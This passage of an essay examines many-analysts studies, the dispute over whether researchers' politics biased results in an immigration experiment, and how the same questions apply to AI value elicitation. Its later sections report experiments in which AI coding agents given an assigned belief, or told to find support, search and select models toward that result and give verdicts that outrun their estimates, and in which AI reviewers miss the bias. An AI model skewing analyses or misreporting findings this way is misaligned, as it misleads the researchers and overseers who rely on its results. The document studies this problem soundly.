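Some critics think better organisers could have prevented much of this disagreement. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the referee data in 2021 and argued that the teams had interpreted an unclear question in different ways. For example, a team trying to isolate referees' prejudice has reason to hold a player's position constant, since defenders may commit more fouls, but a team that only wants to know who gets more red cards does not. Once Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question, the results varied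 only within a narrow range. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute some of the variation in such projects to three avoidable pitfalls.

Some teams made questionable choices or mistakes. Ten teams in the referee project controlled for players' leagues or clubs, but the data listed only where players were at the time of collection, while the red cards came from their whole careers. One team leader found that these controls may have caused some of the nonsignificant results. In the brain-imaging project, seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses showed the opposite pattern from most other teams' maps. At least four of the seven teams had used a model that didn't properly separate the response to a possible gain from the response to the task in general.

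Poor quality doesn't seem to explain most of the variation, though. In the referee project, the teams whose methods their peers rated higher had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise varied about as much as the others. In the project on 100 studies, conclusions were no more robust among analyses that peers rated high quality than among those they rated medium. Peers may overlook mistakes they would make themselves, so these ratings can't rule out widespread errors.

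Giving analysts the same precise question doesn't guarantee agreement either. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate and screened out invalid analyses, but their AI analysts still produced both positive and negative estimates for one question.

The objection is useful for value elicitation, but it doesn't rule out bias. A vague question makes it easier for an analyst's prior to influence the result. Someone who hopes that people want control over AI can count every request for a settings menu as "control", while someone with the opposite hope can count only demands for approval. Careless analysts may also check a welcome result less thoroughly than an unwelcome one.

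Organisers can estimate how much the vagueness matters by running the study twice. One set of teams answers the loosely worded question, and a second set, recruited in the same way, answers the precise one. If the standard deviation of the results falls from 6 points to 4, the variance falls from 36 to 16, which suggests about 56% of the original variance came from the wording. If the correlation between teams' results and their prior expectations also falls, the vague wording probably helped analysts reach the results they expected. Measuring these changes with any precision would take dozens of teams in each set.

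### Separate analyses of the same interviews

Nearly all of this evidence comes from numerical data. Few studies have given the same interviews to separate analysts, and Halpin notes that few researchers have examined the common belief that using several analysts makes qualitative work less biased.

The existing projects are small. Like the 1997 focus-group study, a more recent project had six researchers, who came from various disciplines and separately analysed three interviews with working-class male comedians. They concluded that a diverse team can produce a deeper and richer analysis. That is a reason to welcome differences between analysts, but it doesn't test whether those differences follow the analysts' prior views. In an evaluation of an English home birth service, two teams separately analysed the same interviews and focus groups, one using a rapid method and the other a traditional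 one, so a difference in their findings could come from either the people or the method.

None of these projects had enough analysts to test whether findings leaned towards the analysts' prior views. With six analysts, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

Larger projects have used recorded speech, but not to find out what the speakers wanted. Schweinsberg and colleagues' analysts measured how much scientists talked. Aczel and colleagues mention a project in which 46 teams analysed the same speech recordings, and the teams' conclusions depended on how they measured the sound. No study seems to have had 29 or more teams write down what they expected to find and then interpret the same interviews.

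One likely reason is the time it would take. If an interview takes half an hour to read and code, 200 interviews take a team 100 hours, and 85 teams need 8,500 hours. Short written answers, like those the PRISM survey collected, are more practical. At one minute each, a team could code 1,500 of them in 25 hours, and 85 teams would need 2,125 hours. That is still a large project, but a group of universities or AI companies could manage it.

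### A small version with five teams

A developer could start with five teams and the 200 answers about email:

1. The organisers fix the quantity: the share of these people who want the agent to ask before it sends a message.
2. They ask applicants to predict the share and choose five teams whose predictions differ widely. At least two teams should come from outside the company.
3. Each team records the share it expects and the share it hopes for before it sees any answers.
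4. The teams receive all 200 answers, without names or countries. Each writes its own codebook, codes every answer, decides what to exclude and reports a percentage with a two-sentence conclusion.
5. Each team rates the other four teams' methods without seeing their results.
6. The organisers publish all five results next to the predictions, along with the codebooks and the code for every answer.

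Suppose the teams report these results:

| Team | Expected share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 38% |
| B | 40% | 44% |
| C | 50% | 41% |
| D | 60% | 52% |
| E | 70% | 50% |

Only team D found that a majority wanted the agent to ask first. If the developer had hired that team alone, it might have reported that most people want this. With all five results, the developer can see that this conclusion depends on who did the analysis, and can report a range from 38% to 52%.

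The organisers can also find out where the differences arose by applying every team's counting rule to every team's codes, which gives 25 results. Suppose team A's codes give 38% under its own rule and 47% under team D's. About nine points of the 14-point difference between the two teams' results then come from how they counted, such as whether they kept unclear answers in the total. The other five come from how they read the answers. The organisers could then ask participants what they meant by the answers that teams A and D coded differently.

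The teams that expected higher shares also tended to report them, which may indicate interpretive bias, but the correlation of 0.86 is not statistically significant. With only five teams, it would have to exceed 0.88, and its 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it. The developer should treat the pattern as a reason to run a larger test.

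Five teams can't measure the amount of disagreement precisely either. The standard deviation of these results is 5.9 points, but the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all similar teams runs from about 3.5 to 17 points. Even if all five teams agreed, that would be weak evidence that other teams would too. If one in five of all possible teams would have reached a different conclusion, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that five randomly chosen teams all agreed.

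The developer can learn more about these five teams by giving them more questions. If each team predicts and then answers 20 questions about the same data, the organisers have 100 predictions to compare with results. They should first subtract each question's average prediction from the teams' predictions, and its average result from their results, because teams that correctly guess which wishes are common would otherwise look biased. The comparison could show that team D regularly leans towards its own expectations. The developer would learn much less about analysts in general, because there would still be only five teams.

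## Checking whether analysts' politics predict their results

Many analysts have political commitments on immigration, and one many-analysts study of the topic recorded them before anyone analysed the data. In 2022 its organisers reported that analysts' attitudes made almost no difference to their results. In January 2026 one of the organisers and a new co-author concluded from the same data that attitudes did matter. Later that year, two critics argued that the new finding came from how the pair had analysed the data.

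### The immigration experiment

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues asked teams of one to three researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Most of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists. They all received the same immigration figures for 31 countries and the same international survey, which asks people whether government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and jobs.

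Before the analysis, each researcher rated whether immigration laws should be made tougher or relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed), and said whether they believed that immigration reduces support for social programmes. The organisers therefore knew what the analysts expected to find and something about what they might hope to find. The Many-Analysts Religion Project had asked only about expectations.

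The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect. They then designed their own analyses and submitted a plan before running them, though they could change it later. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

In the end, 71 teams with 158 members produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates showed that immigration significantly reduced support, 17% showed that it significantly increased support, and the rest showed no clear effect. The teams gave 89 verdicts on the hypothesis, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that these data couldn't test it.

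The organisers recorded 107 decisions that several teams had made and tested whether these decisions explained the variation in results. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Researchers' characteristics, including their attitudes and expertise, accounted for at most 1.2%, and Breznau, Rinke and colleagues concluded that prior beliefs "barely predict" the results.

The 1.2% figure understates the possible influence of politics, because most teams submitted at least a dozen models and a team's politics can't explain why its own models gave different estimates. When the organisers looked only at differences between teams, the unexplained share fell to 82%. But they also compared each team's average estimate with its members' attitudes to immigration, and found no significant correlation either.

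### A second look at the same teams

The economist George Borjas later examined the public data and noticed a correlation between the researchers' opinions on immigration and their results, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*. He and Nate Breznau then studied it in detail. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6 to the question about immigration laws. With a few exceptions, they counted a team as anti-immigration if even one member had answered 1 or 2. They needed the looser rule because only about 12 of the 158 researchers had given those answers, and nobody had answered 0. The groups looked like this:

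| Type of team | Teams | Models | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | 0.014 |
| Moderate | 31 | 544 | −0.008 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | −0.019 |

A positive estimate means that immigration goes with more support for social programmes. The average estimates are in the order one would expect if politics affected the results, but they are close together. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033, about a quarter of the distance between the 10th percentile of all the estimates (−0.071) and the 90th (0.052).

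The practical importance of these numbers depends on their units. Borjas and Breznau read −0.071 as a loss of 7 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. That seems far too large, since support would fall by 71 points in a country whose immigrant share rose from 10% to 20%. The 2022 article describes the estimates as standardised, so −0.071 more likely means that support falls by 0.07 standard deviations when immigration rises by one standard deviation.

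Borjas and Breznau's main regression weights teams equally and adjusts for their size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and mix of academic disciplines. The estimated gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the gap could be small, or it could exceed the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

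A City Journal article defending the study described the average skew as small and emphasized the extreme estimates. Among anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were both significantly negative and in the lowest tenth, compared with 2.8% for pro-immigration teams. But each percentage represents about 16 estimates, and because teams usually submitted many similar models, a few teams could have produced most of them.

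Teams whose members believed that immigration reduces support did not report significantly more negative effects. Researchers' expectations were also almost unrelated to their attitudes to immigration law (a correlation of −0.08). If the finding about politics is right, recording only researchers' expectations could miss the views that predict their results.

Analysts' attitudes to immigration law are an imperfect measure of which result they hope for. A reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for welfare programmes. These libertarians would hope for a negative estimate of immigration's effect on that support, while many left-wing supporters of immigration would hope for a positive one.

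### Method as the route from politics to results

An analyst who wants a certain answer doesn't have to change any numbers. She can choose a method that tends to produce it. Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

1. whether to combine the survey's questions about social programmes into one measure
2. whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by how many arrive and leave each year
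3. whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year
4. whether to include every available country
5. whether to include the survey's 2016 round

The teams used 58 different combinations of these choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from all the models that used it. They then replaced every team's estimates with these averages and found a gap of 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With another measure of a team's politics, the share was 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

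This calculation is partly circular. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's own result, which also reflects every other choice the team made. The five choices would then seem to explain the team's result completely, even if something else had produced it. Borjas and Breznau could avoid this problem by running each combination on the data themselves while holding all other choices fixed.

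Other analysts in the experiment rated the teams' methods without seeing the results. The average rating was 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for moderate teams, 0.03 above it for anti-immigration teams and 0.33 below it for pro-immigration teams. This could mean that strong opinions lead to worse analyses, or that reviewers prefer familiar methods. Giving highly rated models more weight didn't shrink the gap between the teams' results, so poor methods alone probably don't explain it.

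The role of method is also the pair's explanation for why the 2022 article missed the effect. Its main test held constant many features of each team's method. Suppose 20 teams estimate how many people want an AI agent to ask before it sends an email. Counting mixed answers as "yes" gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 40%. Of the ten teams that hope for a high figure, eight count the mixed answers, and of the ten that hope for a low one, two do:

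- The first ten teams report an average of 48%.
- The other ten report an average of 42%.
- Among teams that count mixed answers, everyone reports 50%, and among those that don't, everyone reports 40%.

The teams' hopes created the 6-point gap by influencing which counting rule they chose. An organiser who compares only teams with the same rule will therefore find no gap and wrongly conclude that hopes don't matter. To measure the whole effect of hopes, the organiser has to compare teams without adjusting for the counting rule.

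The argument is correct, and anyone testing analysts for bias should follow it. But it explains only part of the difference between the two articles. The simple correlation that Breznau, Rinke and colleagues reported in 2022 wasn't significant, even though it didn't control for method.

### A gap that appears after adjustment

Adjusting for discipline changes the gap most. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report a gap of 0.05 (standard error 0.03) with no adjustments, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. This is larger than the 0.033 above because it counts every team equally. When they adjust for discipline alone, the gap rises to 0.10 (standard error 0.04).

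Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who also reanalysed the data on referees and red cards, reproduced the published numbers in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* but concluded that the numbers aren't robust evidence of bias. In their comment, which *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes at length, they object that teams' politics and results have no clear relationship until the adjustment for discipline creates one.

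Statisticians call this pattern suppression: a third factor hides a relationship, which appears only when they hold that factor constant. Imagine that sociologists tend to read answers about email strictly and computer scientists tend to read them generously. Sixteen teams report these average shares of people who want the agent to ask first:

| | Hoped for a high share | Hoped for a low share |
|---|---|---|
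| Sociologists | 42% (7 teams) | 36% (1 team) |
| Computer scientists | 50% (1 team) | 44% (7 teams) |
| All teams | 43% | 43% |

Within each discipline, teams that hoped for a high share report a share 6 points higher than other teams do. The gap is zero when the disciplines are combined, because most of the teams that hoped for a high share belong to the discipline that reads strictly, which lowers the shares they report. If the disciplines read differently because of their training, the 6-point gap better measures how much teams' hopes affect their results.

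The adjusted gap is also fragile, because it depends on the one sociology team that hoped for a low share and the one computer science team that hoped for a high share. If that sociology team had reported 42% instead of 36%, the adjusted gap would have halved to 3 points.

Auspurg and Brüderl argue that suppression is rare and often means that a model is wrong, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. But Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* argues that suppression can happen more often than people expect, and that a weak simple correlation is a poor guide to which variables to include. In an example from the teaching notes *Suppressor Effects*, women are more liberal than men among both union members (70% to 60%) and non-members (30% to 20%). Yet women are less liberal overall (42% to 48%) because fewer of them belong to unions. Leaving out union membership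 would give the wrong impression of how men and women in similar positions differ.

Borjas and Breznau justify adjusting for discipline on the grounds that different fields teach different methods and a researcher's training may also affect her politics. But this doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the gap larger. It would do so only if pro-immigration researchers were more common in fields whose usual methods give lower estimates, as the hopeful teams are in the table above. If they were more common in fields with higher estimates, the gap would shrink.

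Their argument about method could also apply to discipline. If people's politics influence which field they enter, and the field then influences their methods, politics affects their results partly through discipline. Adjusting for discipline would then remove part of the effect that Borjas and Breznau want to measure. They could defend the adjustment by saying they are asking a narrower question, which is how politics affects the results of analysts with the same training.

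### Four teams in categories of their own

The second objection is to how Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by discipline. Many teams combined several disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau created categories that accounted for the lead researcher's field and the mix of members. Auspurg and Brüderl say this coding effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the claim about politics. They call this an error and report that the effect is no longer significant once they correct it.

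A team can drop out this way without anyone deleting its data. Suppose a seventeenth team joins the example above. It is the only team of philosophers, and it hoped for a low share but reported 60%. An adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others in the same category, so this team has no comparison. The adjusted gap stays at 6 points whether the team reports 60% or 20%. If the analyst puts the philosophers in the same category as the computer scientists, the gap falls to about 5 points.

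Readers can easily miss this because the excluded estimates still count towards the number of observations, which Borjas and Breznau list as 1,253 for every regression in their main table. Four teams out of 71 could easily change the result, because only nine teams were in the anti-immigration group.

The supplement contains two checks on how to code disciplines. One uses a separate category for each of the 28 combinations of disciplines and gives a gap of 0.080, but the 71 teams average only about two and a half per category, which makes single-team categories more likely. The other uses only the lead researcher's discipline, which has six categories. Borjas and Breznau report a gap of 0.068 for this check, with a standard error of 0.028, which is still significant. This is better evidence for their side, although one of its six categories could still contain a single team.

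Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 article. Using the earlier article's choices also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero. Breznau worked on both articles, so readers could reasonably expect an explanation for the changes, but the earlier choices aren't right just because they came first.

### Two collections of models

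Both sides also tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect of politics in 88.2% of them, using a lenient 10% threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant positive effect in only three (3.6%), which were the original article's preferred model and two close variants.

The percentages differ so much because each pair decided which analyses were reasonable enough to include. An analyst who considers discipline controls essential will mostly run models that include them, while one who distrusts those controls or codes disciplines differently will run other models. Adding 100 variants of one model would change the percentage without adding information about the teams.

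Borjas and Breznau suggest that a true effect should fail to appear in about a tenth of models, which is close to what they found. That would be stronger evidence if the models were independent, but they all reuse results from the same 71 teams. If the nine anti-immigration teams reported low estimates by chance, most of the 883 models would reflect that coincidence.

The lack of a significant effect in 81 models also doesn't show that politics had no influence. With 71 teams, even a simple correlation would have to be at least about 0.33 for the experiment to detect it reliably. The 95% interval for the unadjusted gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes both zero and the 0.085 that Borjas and Breznau reported.

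### The reply and the critics' record

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism. They call the claim of a coding error "simply false", point out that their article already acknowledged the small sample, and see no reason to correct their conclusions.

In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas write that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust. They suggest that something other than an interest in robustness may have biased this work. This suggestion is not in the abstract of the version published by the Institute for Replication, an organisation that checks published studies.

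Ten failures in a row would be surprising if the critics had picked studies at random. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* rechecked 110 articles from leading journals and found that 72% of significant estimates survived. If each study had a 28% chance of failing, ten in a row would fail about three times in a million.

But researchers usually check a study because something about it looks wrong, and they may not publish a check that finds nothing. If Auspurg and Brüderl choose studies that each have an 80% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time. The 72% also applies to individual estimates, but a critic can call a whole study fragile because one important estimate fails. So their record could reflect bias, skill at spotting weak studies, or both.

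A critic who hoped to find a mistake could still be right that four teams dropped out of the analysis, and anyone with the public data can check by counting the teams in each category. Similarly, the pattern Borjas noticed before testing it could still be real. But its reported significance is less convincing because the hypothesis came from the same data used to test it. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory.

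### What the data settle

Some points don't depend on which side is right. The teams got very different results from the same data, only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the published numbers are reproducible. The unadjusted gap is in the predicted direction but is not clearly different from zero. It becomes significant when Borjas and Breznau adjust for discipline in their preferred way.

The rest depends on modelling choices. Some categories contain only one team, and the data can't show whether it was an error to define them that way. The gap grows after adjusting for discipline, but the data don't reveal whether discipline is a common cause of politics and method or one of the routes between them. That depends on how researchers choose a field and form their views, which the experiment didn't observe.

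The experiment is best read as weak evidence that politics affected results. The blog post's title, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, is too strong, as its author partly concedes by calling it "intentionally provocative". Borjas and Breznau also overstate the result when they write of a significant effect that is robust across models. Someone who already thought that analysts' politics probably had a modest influence has little reason to change their mind.

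### Testing analysts in a value study

A developer that tests its analysts for bias faces the same problem, because whoever runs the test is also an analyst. Suppose a company gives 40 teams the answers about email and wants to know whether the teams' hopes influenced their results. An employee who wants to report that the research was unbiased could adjust for each team's counting rule, which might remove the gap between teams with different hopes. Another who distrusts the company could try several groupings of disciplines until a gap appeared.

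The organisers can remove many of these choices by fixing the test before the teams submit anything. Each team should report one main estimate, which avoids arguments about how to weight teams that submit several. If each team also records the share it hopes for, as in the small study with five teams, the organisers don't have to guess its preferred result from its politics. They can then register a single correlation between hoped-for and reported shares as the main test, and list any adjustments they will report next to it.

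Organisers can also prevent suppression when they recruit. In the example with 16 teams, the teams in the two disciplines had very different hopes. If the organisers had instead recruited four teams with high hopes and four with low hopes from each discipline, the hopeful teams would have averaged 46% and the others 40%. The gap would be 6 points with or without an adjustment for discipline.

Equal groups also make the comparison more precise. If results vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, comparing 31 teams with 9 gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points, while comparing 20 with 20 gives about 3.7. Even if the groups are balanced by discipline and hopes, they may differ in other ways, such as experience or type of employer.

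Random assignment to blind analysis could deal with those differences. Suppose the teams estimate how much more often daily users than non-users want the agent to ask first. A randomly chosen half must settle on a method while the labels "daily user" and "non-user" are shuffled. If hopes influence the choice of method only when teams can see the results, the gap between hopeful and unhopeful teams should be smaller in the blinded half. With 80 teams, 20 of each kind in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves' gaps would be about 5.3 points. The test could detect a 6-point gap that blinding removed completely, but probably not a smaller effect. Using 80 teams would also be expensive unless AI agents did some of the analyses.

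Blinding would also miss teams that already know which method will give the result they want. Someone who has studied AI users for years may know without looking at the data that counting mixed answers will raise the figure for daily users. The organisers could check for this by asking each team to predict, before it sees any data, how each of several counting rules would change the result. If teams consistently choose the rules they expect to give the answer they hope for, the organisers will have evidence of bias that doesn't depend on how anyone codes disciplines.

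## Using AI agents as independent analysts

Nobody can randomly assign political views to researchers. In the immigration experiment, teams with different attitudes also differed in other ways, so both sides could argue about which differences to adjust for. With AI agents, an organiser can run one model many times on the same data and question, randomly choosing which of two views to put in each run's instructions. If the two sets of runs then produce clearly different results, the instructions caused the difference.

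Agents also leave fuller records than human teams, which seldom list the analyses they tried and dropped. Software can save every model an agent fits, along with the reason the agent gave for trying it.

An agent assigned a view differs from a person who believes it, and may only reproduce how biased researchers behave in its training data. These experiments are therefore better evidence about AI analysts than about human ones. They are still useful for value elicitation, because developers already use AI models to interview participants, code answers and draft rules.

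### Running every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable specification and report all the results. Suppose a team wants to know what share of people want an AI agent to ask before it sends an email. The team could count mixed answers as "yes", count them as "no", or leave them out. It could also keep or drop unclear answers, keep or drop answers given very quickly, and use either of two codebooks. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications.

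Suppose the 24 shares run from 36% to 54%, and only three are above 50%. A team that reported one of those three would have made defensible choices, but readers who saw all 24 wouldn't conclude that most people want the agent to ask.

Someone still has to decide which choices to include, and that decision can change the overall results, as it did when the two sides of the immigration dispute ran 883 and 84 models. Agents can easily produce thousands of specifications, but all the agents may miss the same ones.

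### Opposing beliefs and the same data

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether an assigned belief affects an agent's results. It used four questions that divide human researchers: whether immigration affects support for social programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass.

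For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing beliefs and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 20 times with each, for a total of 160 runs. They told the agent to analyze the data rigorously but never told it what result to find. In each of ten rounds, the agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

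On immigration, agents with the pro-immigration belief reported estimates averaging 0.020 higher than agents with the opposite belief, a difference of two percentage points in support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. A gap remained when Miao and colleagues switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they made every agent estimate the same quantity. Opposing beliefs also produced gaps on the other three questions.

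They also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and support for social programmes. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear. Agents on each side had found chance patterns that supported their assigned belief.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Miao and colleagues report a gap of 0.028 between human teams in the immigration experiment, which makes the agents' gap about 72% as large. But critics dispute the human gap. The comparison also groups the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support, and that expectation was almost unrelated to their attitudes to immigration law. In addition, the human estimates are probably in standard deviations, while the agents' are in percentage points of support. The 72% may therefore compare quite different things, but the gap between the agents doesn't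 depend on the human comparison.

### Search and selection

The log records nearly identical first-round results for agents with opposing beliefs. The gap between their results grew over the next nine rounds as they searched in different directions, and it widened again when each agent selected its final model.

The agents spent much of their search on how to measure immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used yearly arrivals and departures tended to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used the yearly figures were 2.2 times those of an anti-immigration agent.

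Agents also reacted differently to the same result. When simple models gave small negative estimates, one anti-immigration agent noted a consistent negative effect. A pro-immigration agent with almost the same numbers suspected that other differences between countries explained the estimates, and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a sensible precaution, and across all the agents' models it slightly favoured negative results, so the bias lay in which result the agent thought needed checking.

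An invented example shows how search and selection add up. Two agents analyse the answers about email, and each fits 100 models whose results have a standard deviation of 6 points. One agent hopes for a high share and the other for a low one:

- **Selection alone:** Both agents' models average 45%. The first reports a result near its 90th percentile, 52.7%, and the second reports one near its 10th, 37.3%. The gap is about 15 points.
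- **Search and selection:** The first agent's models average 47% and the second's 43%. If they select in the same way, they report 54.7% and 35.3%, a gap of about 19 points.

If the organisers used a program to report the median result from each agent's models, the gap would fall to about 4 points. The agents would no longer choose which result to report, but they would still choose which models to run.

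### What a reviewer of the final report can see

Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check a summary of each final analysis, about as detailed as the description in a typical publication. The reviewer looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Pass rates did not differ clearly between agents with opposing beliefs, and the gaps above include only reports that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them (78%).

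These reviews are weak evidence that the analyses were sound. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. If it passed 86% of those 40, as it did overall, chance alone would produce about the same agreement:

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70

The reviews are better evidence that a reader of the final reports would have missed the bias. A reviewer can judge whether one model is reasonable, but needs the log to see why the agent chose it over the other 99.

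An audit by Bertran and colleagues suggests that logs help. Their AI auditor read the full record of 4,946 runs, in which four models analysed three datasets under five sets of instructions. It rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest instructions to find support for the hypothesis. When the instructions only stated a belief for or against the hypothesis, the auditor rejected about the same share of runs as with neutral instructions. It may have missed subtler bias in those runs, or they may have contained little bias.

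### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also used the immigration data but found almost no effect of an assigned belief. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one added an anti-immigration belief, and one asked for results that "most closely align with the hypothesis" that immigration reduces support.

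They separated estimates, which are the numbers the models produce, from verdicts, which are the agents' conclusions about the hypothesis. The runs that ended in a verdict of "support" were:

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Find support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Assigning the belief moved both agents' average estimate only from −0.008 to −0.007, and the small changes in verdicts could easily be due to chance. The agents did change some methods. Claude Code included more countries, for example, and Codex more often adjusted for stable differences between countries and survey years.

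Even those changes in method are uncertain, because none of the 193 features of the analyses that Alizadeh and colleagues compared showed a statistically clear change. With 20 runs per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two shares near 50% is about 31 percentage points. The largest change for Claude Code was 37.5 points, but chance could produce a few that large among so many comparisons.

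Instructing Claude Code to find support raised the share of its verdicts that reported support from 10% to 90%. Its estimates changed far less. The average share of significantly negative estimates per run rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking only the estimates would therefore have missed most of the effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with eight of 20 when it was told to find support. But the rules seem to have given little protection. In their data, none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support. At least six of the eight support-seeking runs with a rule did, because 18 of the 20 support-seeking runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule.

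Claude Code wrote those rules under the same instruction that asked for support, and only two of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A rule works better if someone other than the agent writes it and a program applies it. In the diet study, for example, a program could apply the team's rule for wording the conclusion before any agent drafts the report.

Human analysts can also reach verdicts that don't match their estimates. In the original immigration experiment, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

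### Why the two experiments may differ

The two experiments used the same survey but differed in at least five ways:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Assigned belief | A paragraph, with a reminder every round | One sentence at the start |
| Comparison | Pro-immigration with anti-immigration | Anti-immigration with neutral |
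| Planning | New choices after each round of results | A written plan before any analysis |
| Result | One model selected from 100 | All models, plus a verdict |

Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models, which may be harder to influence. But Miao and colleagues found gaps with models from both companies, so the choice of company is an unlikely explanation.

The instructions differed more. Miao and colleagues told agents to approach the analysis from their assigned perspective and trust their own judgement about which findings were "most credible and important", which is closer to permission to select results than a stated belief alone. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents not to tune results and mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect. Bertran and colleagues' results also suggest that the instructions matter. A stated belief only modestly changed how often their agents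 supported a hypothesis, but moving from the most sceptical instructions to the strongest request for support raised the rate by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

The reporting rules probably matter too. An agent that has to write its plan before it sees any results is much like Miao and colleagues' agents in round one, when opposing beliefs made almost no difference. And an average over every model an agent runs can't reveal bias from selecting one. The experiments are compatible if a belief affects the result mainly when an agent can look at results, try again and choose.

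Neither experiment can confirm this, because the models, instructions and reporting rules all differed at once. A new experiment could test two options for each of the three, in all eight combinations. Running each combination 20 times for each of two opposing beliefs would take 320 runs and cost about $540 at Miao and colleagues' price.

### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Readers of a single result need to know how unusual it is compared with the results of other reasonable analyses. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which is the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead keeps the analysis fixed and measures how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

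Suppose a team reports that 54% of people want an AI agent to ask before it sends an email. The organisers sample 200 acceptable analyses of the same answers, and six of them give 54% or more:

m = 6 / 200 = 0.03

This version counts only results that are extreme in the same direction. Miao and colleagues mostly use a two-sided version, which doubles the smaller tail and would give 0.06. Researchers should therefore report which version they use.

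If the 200 analyses were independent, the 95% interval for the one-sided value would run from about 0.01 to 0.06. The interval could be much wider if the analyses came from two agents that fitted 100 models each, because an agent's models tend to resemble one another.

The Agentic Bootstrap is Miao and colleagues' way of getting such a sample:

1. A language model writes several roles for the agents, here pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral.
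2. Each role gets 20 runs, and software logs every model the agents fit.
3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with serious errors.
4. The organisers compare the reported result with those that remain.

For immigration, this produced over 6,000 models for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% interval from a single model, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of people did.

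Miao and colleagues then calculated two-sided m-values for 897 models from the human teams. If those models had been typical of the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The researchers read this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect differences in method, since about 20% of the human models used methods that never appeared in the agents' collection.

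The m-value can also make a correct answer look suspicious. In the invented study from the first section, the true share was 30%, but every analyst's way of counting added 10 points. If agents count the same way and their results have a standard deviation of 6 points, a report of 40% will look typical, while the correct 30% will get a one-sided m-value of about 0.05.

### Analyses that agents don't try

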